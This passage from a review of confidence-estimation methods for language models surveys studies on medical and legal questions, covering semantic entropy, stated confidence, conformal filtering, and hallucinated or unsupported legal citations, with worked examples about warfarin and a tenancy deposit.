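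Stated confidence was the measure most affected by rewording. In one case, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer ranged from 5% to 95%, depending on how the researchers asked for the number. Stated confidence also changed little when the meaning of an answer changed. On a biology question whose answer is the ovary, GPT-4o gave 90% to each phrasing of the correct answer and 95% to a wrong answer, the Fallopian tube.

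Only P(true) and token probability scores changed more than random numbers did when the meaning changed. The rescaled probabilities and the trained classifier look very steady, partly because their scores fall in a narrow range. Squeezing all of a method's scores between 0.60 and 0.70 would make it steady without making it more informative.

A clinic could run this kind of test on its own chatbot without paying anyone to mark answers. For example, it could change 1,200 mg to 12,000 mg in claim C and see whether confidence falls. Passing wouldn't prove much, since the test counts any change in confidence as a pass, even one that favours the worse answer. Two different suggestions for a sore back may also deserve the same confidence. Xia and colleagues tested only factual questions and left out methods that compare sampled answers, so their results are little help in judging support counting.

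### How far experts agree

Better grading can improve the labels only so far for advice such as claim D ("call your clinic before you take anything new"), because competent graders disagree. The physicians who marked replies in HealthBench split on more than a fifth of cases. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a system for building clinical language models, measures their agreement another way, using 29,511 judgements with two to five physicians each. Each physician's marks matched those of the others with a macro F1 of 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement and random marks score about 0.5 at most. The language model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the same physicians.

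That makes the model about as good as a physician at predicting another physician's marks. Both could still be wrong, and any errors in the marks limit how well a confidence method tested against them can appear to perform.

The results are similar in law. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 legal and financial questions, each with 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. For 101 of them, two experts marked the same answers independently. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the answers met about half the criteria, the experts would have disagreed on about one criterion in five. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.605. These figures combine law and finance, so they don't measure agreement among lawyers alone.

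Reviewers accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. The experts therefore seem to agree more on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it. Disagreement over unstructured advice could well be greater, since the criteria were meant to be objective enough that most readers would give the same mark.

### Predicting the experts instead of the truth

One response is to have the model report, as its confidence, the share of clinicians it expects to endorse the advice. The Brier penalty also suits this target, because the average penalty against one randomly chosen clinician's vote is smallest when the model reports the true share, q. Evaluators can therefore use split votes without forcing them into "right" or "wrong". Because clinicians disagree, even a perfect forecast has an average penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.16 when q is 0.8.

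Majority votes hide how much raters disagree. Suppose 60% of clinicians would endorse a piece of advice. A majority of a random panel of three would endorse it about 65% of the time, and a majority of a random panel of 101 about 98% of the time. A model that reports 60% confidence would look almost calibrated against the small panels and badly underconfident against the large ones, although the clinicians' views are the same.

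Checking calibration this way doesn't need a large panel for every claim. One vote on each of 400 claims made with 80% confidence would be enough to estimate their average endorsement to within about four percentage points. Judging a single claim is much harder, because a panel of five has a standard error of 18 points if the true endorsement rate is 80%.

The benchmark comparisons in the last section all used right-or-wrong marks, so they don't show whether any method can predict expert endorsement. The HealthBench data suggest this would be difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas found that about 82% of the variation was specific to the individual case. Surface features of the text predicted disagreement with an AUROC of only 0.58, and embeddings did no better than chance. The quality of the reply predicted it somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.69, with most disagreement over middling replies.

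Expert endorsement is also a poor substitute for checking a claim that can be checked. Experts can share a mistake, and a majority may not have heard of new guidance. The result also depends on which experts vote. Pharmacists and family doctors might vote differently on claim D, and a lawyer's view of a time limit depends on the jurisdiction. A clinic should still check the facts for claims A to C and use the expert vote only for the recommendation. Even then, a low vote may only mean that the chatbot should have asked the patient what other medicines they take.

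## Evidence from clinical questions

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a perspective article, calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". The article relies on tests by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the questions closest to medicine came from a life-sciences set. Other groups have since tested semantic entropy and several rival methods on medical material, but much of that material consists of exam questions with known answers. There are fewer studies of tasks that more closely resemble answering the warfarin patient.

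### Exam questions with a list of options

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models, dating from 2023 to early 2025, on 1,810 exam questions in 11 specialties, from cardiology to occupational therapy. A program used the option letter to both mark and group the answers, so no judge had to decide whether two passages of medical text meant the same thing.

In this easier form, semantic entropy did best overall, ahead of token probabilities and stated confidence, and it worked on nearly all the models. But its reliability varied with the subject, which the overall figures hide. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, at about 89%, but it was worse calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, which got about 85% right. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model adapted to medicine, was the most accurate on questions about procedures and operations (72%), but its uncertainty scores there were the least reliable.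 In speech and language pathology, all ten models got between 27% and 35% right, when guessing would give 25%.

Testoni and Calixto also tried a score that takes less computation because it needs only one answer per question. For the two models that reason before they answer, they measured the length of the reasoning and counted the self-directed questions and the uses of "Wait" in it. A simple regression combined the three measures into a confidence score. This score performed almost as well as semantic entropy, but the researchers had to train the regression on marked answers to 40% of the questions.

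Conformal prediction suits exam questions because the options form a fixed list. In *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025) scored each option by how often the model chose it and returned every option that passed a threshold. Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters met their target error rates on three sets of exam questions. Testoni and Calixto applied a similar method to three models with 70 billion parameters, aiming to include the right option 90% of the time.

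| Model | Right option included | Average number of options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the target in all six specialties and for every type of question. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence and a threshold that did not carry over from the calibration questions to the test questions. Repeated errors may also have contributed. OpenBioLLM-70B met the target on average but reached only 86.2% on infectious diseases.

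### When the right option is missing

A patient's question may rest on a false assumption, unlike an exam question, which always has a right answer among its options. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested how models' uncertainty changes when the right option is removed. They compared eight uncertainty methods on 12 models from 2024 and 2025, using multiple-choice questions about 1,680 medical images that ranged from MRI scans to tissue slides. The best model got only 47% of the original questions right.

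On those original questions, the probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best scores for separating right answers from wrong ones in 11 of the 12 models. For the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this probability had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for semantic entropy. Testoni and Calixto did not test this score in their text-only study, so the two results don't conflict. The score can't be used for ordinary advice, which has no option letter.

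Uncertainty scores worked best where the model was already accurate, so a clinic relying on them would get the least reliable warnings on the types of image with the most errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of the MRI questions correctly, and its scores were most reliable there. On endoscopy images and tissue slides, it answered 32% to 34% correctly, no method had an AUROC much above 0.60, and ECE was around 0.40. Many other pairings of model and method showed the same pattern, though at least one showed the reverse.

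Fazla and colleagues then changed the answer options. Adding "None of the options is correct" while leaving the right answer in place lowered the models' accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Replacing the right answer with that phrase lowered it by 12 to 33 points. Average uncertainty rarely rose to match the drop in accuracy, and sometimes it fell. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy dropped from 42% to below 10%, while the ECE of semantic entropy rose from 0.33 to 0.66.

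The warfarin patient could create a similar problem by asking "How much ibuprofen can I take?", which assumes that some dose is safe. The experiment used images and fixed options, so it doesn't show how often this happens in conversation.

Fazla and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty on the original question could predict which correct answers would later fail. On average, the answers that failed had higher initial uncertainty in all 96 pairings of model and method when the extra option was added alongside the right answer, and in 85 of them when it replaced the right answer.

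Predicting individual failures was harder. The researchers describe two models in detail, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1 Mini. When the right answer was still available, initial uncertainty predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and method. When the right answer was removed, the range was 0.53 to 0.65, even though more than half of the previously correct answers now failed. The abstract's claim that uncertainty "reliably anticipates" these failures is too strong for single answers, and the paper's discussion is more cautious. A developer might be able to use the scores to find fragile types of question, but a clinic couldn't use them to decide which replies to hold back.

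### Short answers in the model's own words

*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) removed the answer options from 1,670 questions from UK specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology, making the test closer to a real consultation. The question bank is private, so GPT-4o (August 2024 version) was unlikely to have learned the answers in training. The model gave a short answer to each question ten times and judged which answers meant the same and whether they matched the exam key.

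Half of the answers were right. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a score based on the probability the model assigns to its own wording. The discrete version of semantic entropy reached 0.75. Semantic entropy did about as well on questions that required clinical reasoning (0.77) as on questions of fact (0.74), although GPT-4o got far fewer of the reasoning questions right.

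Performance was lower for longer answers.

| Length of answer | Accuracy | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Perplexity, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 characters | 88% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Over 60 characters | 36% | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The drop in semantic entropy's AUROC is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the shortest answers runs from 0.74 to 1.00. The longer answers were also wrong much more often, so length may not be the cause. Even the "long" answers were short. Claim C alone ("Up to 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day is safe with warfarin.") has 56 characters, so it would not have qualified. The study therefore can't show what happens with a reply of several sentences.

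The marking rule also favoured semantic entropy. For that method, the program marked an answer from the largest group and counted the question as wrong if two groups tied for largest. If five answers give the right diagnosis and five give a wrong one, the tie makes the question count as wrong and the even split gives it a high entropy, so the method gets credit for predicting an error that the marking rule helped to create. The researchers marked perplexity on a different answer, the one with the lowest perplexity, so some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.62 may come from the marking. AUROC did not change significantly when they varied how many answers in the largest group had to match the key.

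Three specialists then checked 105 of the questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 against their marks, and perplexity had 0.57. The specialists also found that GPT-4o had grouped the answers entirely correctly for only 30% of the questions. A grouping counted as correct only if each group had a distinct meaning that all its answers shared. Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that imperfect groups still carry useful information, which is plausible if the model splits its answers into more groups when its uncertainty is high.

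A breakdown of the marks makes the 0.97 figure harder to trust. The reported percentages imply that all ten answers fell into a single group for 21 questions. The specialists judged that this group matched the right answer for 19 of them, but they accepted the lowest-perplexity answer for only 12. That answer belonged to the group, so the two counts should have been much closer. For the 19 questions with two groups, the difference was reversed, with the largest group judged right for 2 and the lowest-perplexity answer for 7.

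The specialists apparently judged different things in the two cases. A group that mixes several meanings can't properly match the exam key, so bad grouping could make an answer count as wrong even when GPT-4o had the facts right. A patient reads only one answer, and by the specialists' marks for single answers, 9 of the 21 replies with no measured uncertainty were wrong.

### Radiology images and the questions left unanswered

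*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested short free-text answers from GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) to 706 questions about medical images. A trained medical student reviewed the marks, and two senior radiologists settled the uncertain cases.

Each model answered every question 15 times, and the program withheld the answer if semantic entropy was above 0.3 (the maximum was 1.18, using base-10 logarithms). GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52% to 76%, but it answered only 47% of the questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 55% to 68%, and it answered 71% of the questions. The abstract gives GPT-4.1's final accuracy as 64%, but the combined results for the two sets of images give 68%.

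Much of the improvement came from withholding one difficult type of question. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on the larger set of images, which has 125 questions of each type.

| Question | Accuracy, all answers | Number answered after filtering | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of scan is this? | 83% | 115 | 85% |
| Which plane does it show? | 76% | 117 | 78% |
| Which organ does it show? | 81% | 110 | 84% |
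| What is abnormal? | 13% | 31 | 10% |

The filter answered 373 of these 500 questions and got 76% right. A rule that refused every question about abnormalities and answered the rest would have answered 375 and got 80% right, without drawing any extra samples. With GPT-4o, the filter was more accurate than this rule (79% against 74%), but it answered 70 fewer questions.

On questions about abnormalities, which a patient would care about most, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 14% to 36%, but it answered only 11 of the 125. On a separate set of 206 hospital cases that required a diagnosis, GPT-4.1 answered 126 and its accuracy rose from 35% to 45%. Errors that the model repeated still passed the filter. In one example from Wienholt and colleagues, GPT-4o confidently named the wrong kind of scan.

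### The same exam with and without options

*Calibrated?*, another 2026 paper by Testoni and Calixto, compares multiple choice and free text more directly, though its main purpose was to test whether irrelevant facts about a patient disturb a model's confidence. Testoni and Calixto took 2,364 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, now about a year old, and again grouped the answers by option.

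Adding that the patient identifies as homosexual lowered accuracy for all nine models, and the drop was statistically significant for seven. Saying that the patient identifies as heterosexual usually had a smaller effect. The largest drop was 7.2 percentage points, for OpenBioLLM-70B, whose Brier score worsened by 32%. GPT-4.1 Mini lost 3.1 points of accuracy while its confidence fell by only 0.1 points, so a confidence threshold would have missed the change. Combining sexual orientation with religion often worsened the results more than either detail did alone.

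The researchers also made the questions open-ended by removing the answer options, and tested three models on them. GPT-5 Mini rewrote the questions, grouped the answers by meaning and marked them against the exam key. An intensive care doctor agreed with 89% of the sampled marks. The added sentence still had an effect, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points. In one case, the model changed its explanation for a patient's kidney failure from liver disease to HIV with high confidence, although nothing in the case description supported the change. The researchers acknowledge that identity can be statistically related to some conditions, so the added details may sometimes be medically relevant.

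The results without any added sentence also show the effect of removing the answer options. The last column of this table gives the Brier score for a baseline that uses the model's average accuracy as the confidence in every answer. Useful confidence scores should have a lower Brier score than this baseline.

| Model and format | Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score | Constant confidence |
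|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, options | 89% | 93% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.1, free text | 69% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-30B, options | 73% | 83% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-30B, free text | 50% | 88% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, options | 58% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | 37% | 71% | 0.32 | 0.23 |

All three models beat the constant score when they were given answer options, but did worse than it when they answered in free text. Without the options, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 20 points but its confidence fell by less than three, while the other two models became less accurate and more confident.

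The two formats may not have used identical questions, and their confidence scales may differ. Testoni and Calixto define confidence as one minus the ratio of entropy to its maximum. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, confidence is 50% on a scale that allows four options but 70% on one that allows ten. Some of the overconfidence could therefore come from the scale, and calibrating on labelled answers could correct that part. The Brier score also doesn't show how well the free-text scores rank answers. Still, a clinic could not reuse a threshold that worked on multiple-choice questions for free text.

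### Extracting facts from medical documents

To answer the warfarin patient's question well from a drug label, a chatbot first has to read the label correctly. Shrestha and Kim (2026) tested this step in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*. GPT-4.1 extracted drug names, conditions, side effects and similar details from 1,000 US drug labels, and GPT-5 Mini checked them against the text. Shrestha and Kim then set thresholds on token probability to limit the share of accepted details that were wrong.

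Only 2.3% of all the extracted details were wrong, so the filter could meet a 5% error limit overall without rejecting any. But meeting the same limit in the drug interactions section of the labels meant rejecting 60% of the details. In the section on use in children, where only 74% of the details were right, the filter rejected everything. A single threshold for all sections would have accepted nearly all of these details, because the long, easy lists of side effects kept the average error rate low.

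The second test used 100 chest X-ray reports that physicians had annotated. GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick, both from spring 2025, extracted the body parts and findings. At a limit of 5%, the filter rejected every detail from both models. At 10%, it rejected 59% of GPT-4.1's details and 20% of Llama-4-Maverick's, although the two models extracted details about equally well. Llama-4-Maverick's confidence better separated right details from wrong ones.

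Both models exceeded the 10% limit on the test reports. About 12% of the accepted details from GPT-4.1 and 13% of those from Llama-4-Maverick were wrong. Shrestha and Kim describe their limit as guaranteed, but they choose the loosest threshold that meets it on the calibration cases, without the usual margin for a new, unseen case.

The models were mostly underconfident on the drug labels and overconfident on the X-ray reports. Shrestha and Kim attribute this difference to the more regular structure of the labels. The marking may also explain some of it, because a language model marked the details from the labels, while the X-ray details had to match the physicians' annotations exactly. Choosing slightly too many words from an X-ray report therefore counted as an error.

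Results were worst for findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain, with phrases such as "cannot exclude". GPT-4.1 got 31% of these extractions right, and Llama-4-Maverick got 44%. When each category had its own threshold, the filter rejected all of these extractions at the 10% limit. Rejecting them is safer than accepting errors, but it also removes doubts that the radiologist recorded on purpose.

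### Long answers to health questions

The tests closest to the warfarin reply are of methods that filter long answers claim by claim. Cherian and colleagues applied their conformal methods to about 4,300 health questions, including questions about medicines. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o split them into claims.

GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims by checking whether a reference answer supported them. Physicians wrote the reference answers for only 201 of the questions, and many of the others came from language models. A claim such as "call your clinic" therefore counted as false if the reference left it out, even if it was correct, and a wrong claim could count as true if the reference contained the same mistake.

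The filter was designed to leave at least 90% of answers with no unsupported claims. With support counts as the score, it kept 24% of claims on average. Cherian and colleagues then learned the best weighting of four confidence scores, which raised the average to 39%, or about four claims in an answer of ten.

When they instead let the stated probability vary so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims, the probability ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rate. For their example question, "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer. A 63% guarantee kept almost all of it, but at that level more than a third of the answers would contain an unsupported claim.

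In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) reused these answers and labels but limited the average share of kept claims that are false, rather than the chance that an answer contains any false claim. This limit is much looser. If 100 answers keep ten claims each, a 10% limit allows 100 false claims, which could mean one in every answer.

This target also makes the threshold harder to set, because a stricter filter can raise the share of false claims in a reply. Suppose claim C, the invented dose, scores 0.7 and claim D, the advice to call the clinic, scores 0.6. The original reply has one false claim in four, or 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes D and leaves one false claim in three, or 33%. The share falls to zero only when the threshold passes 0.7.

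Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the strictest threshold and relax it step by step, stopping before the average error on the calibration set first exceeds the limit. They also count the unknown new case as if it had the largest possible error. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method stayed within every limit tested. It kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. The proved limit is slightly weaker than the target because it includes an extra term, which is small only if error changes smoothly with the threshold and no single calibration case has much influence.

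Both studies support the mathematics of filtering on health questions. They provide much less evidence about medical safety, because both use the same labels, which an old model produced. If some of those labels are wrong, comparing the two studies' results won't reveal it.

### Diagnoses, notes and missing clinicians

Few studies have tested confidence scores on free-text advice, clinical notes or lists of possible diagnoses and had clinicians mark the results. The specialists in the obstetrics study marked short exam answers, and the radiologists marked short answers about images. No clinician in either study judged each claim in a full reply to a patient.

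*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real consultation, but it uses simulated patients and a language model as the grader. Llama-3.1-70B, released in 2024, played the patients in 150 cases. The system had to ask about eight aspects of the symptoms before making a diagnosis. It then sampled five sets of possible diagnoses and calculated semantic entropy over them.

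The full system found the right diagnosis in 49.3% of cases, compared with 38.0% for a version without the required questions or repeated samples. The grader accepted a case if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the combined list, so drawing five samples gave the full system more chances to be right. Cases with more complete symptom information had slightly lower entropy (correlation −0.18), but this doesn't show whether wrong diagnoses had higher entropy.

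The entropy formula is also a poor fit for this task. It pools all the diagnoses from the five samples and divides their entropy by the highest value possible for that number of different diagnoses. Suppose all five samples list the same four conditions. Each condition makes up a quarter of the pool, so the score is 1, the maximum, even though the samples agree completely. Doctors list several possible diagnoses on purpose, so a high score can reflect a sensible list rather than doubt.

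Using language models in place of clinicians becomes riskier as the text gets longer. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six open models with radiologists at detecting false statements in clinical summaries. Consistency scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, which the paper describes as rather low. The models missed some false statements and reported some that were not there. The intensive care doctor's 89% agreement with GPT-5 Mini was on the easier task of matching a free-text answer to an exam key.

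Another problem is that clinical notes often contain doubts that a summary should keep. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, sorted the expressions into five levels, and tested whether three language models preserved them when working with the text. The models often did so less than half the time, and they had particular trouble with neighbouring levels of certainty. If a model changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" in every sampled summary, semantic entropy won't detect the change.

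## Evidence from legal questions

Three things make it harder to label a legal claim right or wrong. Legal advice depends on place and date even more than medical advice does. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding in any country, but a tenant's rights can differ between jurisdictions and can change overnight when a new statute takes effect. A chatbot may also cite a real case that doesn't support its point. Where the courts haven't settled a question, two competent lawyers can give opposite answers.

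### Labelling a short answer about a deposit

Suppose a tenant moves out after three years. The landlord keeps the £900 deposit to pay for repainting, then offers to return half of it, and the tenant asks a chatbot what to do. The answer makes four claims, which cite an invented statute and an invented case:

- **E.** Section 12 of the Rented Homes Act gives the landlord 30 days to return the deposit.
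- **F.** In *Marsh v Oakden*, the court held that landlords can't charge for ordinary wear.
- **G.** Faded paint after three years is ordinary wear.
- **H.** You should turn down the offer and sue.

To check claim E, a grader needs to know where the flat is and when the tenancy ended, as well as what section 12 says. The tenant may not have told the chatbot the location or the date. Suppose the legislature has cut the period to 14 days for tenancies that end on or after 1 July. Claim E is then right for a tenant who left in June and wrong for one who left in August. If the flat is across the border, where the Act doesn't apply, the claim is wrong for both.

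For claim F, the grader must check whether the case exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is correct. Suppose the landlord in *Marsh v Oakden* lost for missing the deadline, and the judgment mentions wear only in its summary of the tenant's argument. The case is then real but doesn't support the claim, which could still be correct because of another case. A grader who only looks up the case name would mark F right, while one who reads the judgment would object that the case doesn't support it.

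Claim G is contestable. One lawyer might say that all paint fades in three years, and another that this paint faded because the tenant smoked. If no court has ruled on similar facts, only a ruling in this dispute could settle the matter, and there won't be one if the parties reach a deal. A confidence of 70% in G could mean that there is a 70% chance a court would agree with G, or that seven in ten lawyers would agree with it.

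The advice in H depends on that number. Suppose suing costs £100, which the tenant gets back only by winning. If the chance of winning is p, the average result in pounds is

900p − 100(1 − p) = 1,000p − 100.

The landlord's offer is worth £450, so suing is worth more on average only if p is above 55%. If a chatbot put the chance at 70% when it was really 50%, it would persuade the tenant to turn down £450 for a gamble worth £400 on average. The tenant therefore needs a calibrated probability, which a good ranking of the four claims wouldn't provide. Even with a reliable figure of 60%, a tenant who can't afford to lose might sensibly settle.

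A fair test would check the citations in E and F against the sources for a stated place and date. It would treat G as a forecast or ask a panel of lawyers to judge it. Testing H would also require knowing the tenant's circumstances.

### Real citations that don't support the text

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *Hallucination-Free?*, which tested commercial legal research tools. These tools search a legal database and write an answer from the documents they find. The researchers called an otherwise correct answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source that didn't support it or didn't apply, such as a case from the wrong jurisdiction. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was misgrounded or contained a false statement.

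The group put 202 questions to each tool in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about one in three. These rates combine false statements with unsupported citations, so they don't show how common unsupported citations were on their own. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the results because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

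The examples show how hard these errors are to spot. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI recited a Missouri law on unauthorised camping from a judgment that had held the law unconstitutional. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge. A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the claim.

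Such errors also reach the courts. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them (42%), someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

Support counting can miss these errors too. If all ten sampled answers cite *Marsh v Oakden* for the rule on wear, claim F gets full support.

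Labels of this kind can be fairly consistent. Magesh and colleagues graded the answers by hand, and another grader who regraded 48 of them agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, compared with 0.589 for the legal and financial experts in PRBench. The two grading schemes differ, but graders plausibly agree more readily about whether a source supports a sentence than about whether advice is good. Magesh and colleagues did not test any confidence scores.

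### An early test of agreement

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) had already tested one kind of confidence on American case law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and asked four models, all from 2023, short questions about them. Some questions were simple, such as which judge wrote the opinion, and others were harder, such as whether two Supreme Court cases agree. On questions with a recorded answer, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

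The researchers measured confidence by drawing ten more answers to each question and calculating the share that matched the model's main answer. The table gives the calibration error before and after they rescaled these shares, a correction that requires labelled answers.

| Model | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
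| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate but was worse calibrated than two weaker models, so its errors were more likely to come with high confidence. Calibration was also worse on complex tasks and on cases from lower courts, which is discouraging for people with ordinary local disputes, since these seldom reach a supreme court.

Rescaling improved Llama 2's calibration by lowering all its confidences below 0.3. Such low confidences are appropriate for a model that is usually wrong, but they give a lawyer little help in choosing which answers to trust.

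Five tasks, such as stating a case's central holding (the legal point it decided), had no answer key. For these, Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so this gives a minimum error rate, which was at least 63% for central holdings. They declined to treat agreement as evidence of truth, since a model can repeat a wrong answer. For example, when asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to say that the litigation had ended there. Many such cases go back to a lower court, but the test found few contradictions because the model repeated the same answer.

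### When none of the options is right

A lawyer searching for a case to support a point may find that none of the results supports it. Demir tested whether models recognise this situation, using CaseHOLD, an existing set of questions. Each question gives a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the court's summary of the earlier holding removed. The model has to pick the removed summary from five options. The labels come from the courts' own words, so nobody has to pay lawyers to write them.

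Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, which made "none" the right answer.

The study compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models". A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The first decision model, Jev, came out in September 2026. The table shows seven of the ten models, with the decision models in the first four rows. The AUROC is for the probability of "none" and is available only for the decision models.

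| Model | Picks a holding when none is right | Says "none" when one is right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.78 |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 0.86 |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | – |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected a quarter of the questions that had a correct answer. Perplexity's pplx-decider picked wrong holdings almost twice as often, yet its probabilities separated answerable from unanswerable questions better. A firm could make pplx-decider more cautious by lowering the probability at which it answers "none", but it would still do slightly worse than Gemini. With the threshold set so that both models wrongly reject 4.2% of answerable questions, pplx-decider identifies 57.7% of the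 unanswerable ones and Gemini identifies 62.2%.

In a pilot, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence on 1,000 of the questions, which the main study did not ask the ordinary models to do. When no holding was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

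The stated confidence was still useful. Rejecting every answer below 0.90 cut wrong picks to about the level Demir achieved by letting a decision model veto answers. But the average stated confidence for wrong picks is so close to 0.90 that the choice of threshold must matter a great deal. A lawyer who chose 0.80 because it sounded cautious would probably have stopped far fewer errors, and finding a better threshold requires labelled questions.

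Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. On the 3,720 questions kept for this test, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where the system sends a question to a person although the correct holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. To compare such policies, Demir uses the score

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews,

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. The two policies break even when 18.4k + 3.0 = 9.4k + 12.7, or k = 1.08. Requiring agreement is therefore better if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a wasted lookup, and courts can fine lawyers for wrong citations. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person and left about 2% or fewer with a wrong citation.

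These figures understate the lawyer's work because they count only the unnecessary reviews. About 31% of the questions have no correct holding, and even when the system correctly cites nothing for them, someone still has to look for an authority. With those questions included, at least 35% of all questions would end without a citation under the agreement rule, compared with about 22% for Gemini alone.

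Firms that can't send client documents to an outside service could run a small model of their own. Demir trained one, Qwen3-8B, to copy Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions without giving it the right answers. Its ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025 and its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 63.8%, so it was very well calibrated but still wrong on more than a third of the questions. Training on the right answers instead gave similar calibration and 74.9% accuracy.

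The six ordinary models were all smaller, cheaper versions, run with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current models might do better. The questions are also much narrower than a request for advice, because the model sees a short list of options and the correct one is whatever the court wrote. Demir notes that authority can also be missing in other ways, such as when a later court has overruled the case or the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

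### Confident errors on Indian contract law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested a task closer to giving advice. They wrote 60 short disputes about Indian contract law and put them to three consumer services early in 2026. Each service had to give a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers then calculated a high-confidence error rate:

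(wrong verdicts with confidence of at least 9) ÷ (all verdicts).

| Service | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of at least 9 | High-confidence error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 9.1 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 9.4 |

All of Meta AI's wrong verdicts had a confidence of at least 9, so a user who ignored its answers with confidence below 9 would still have seen every wrong verdict.

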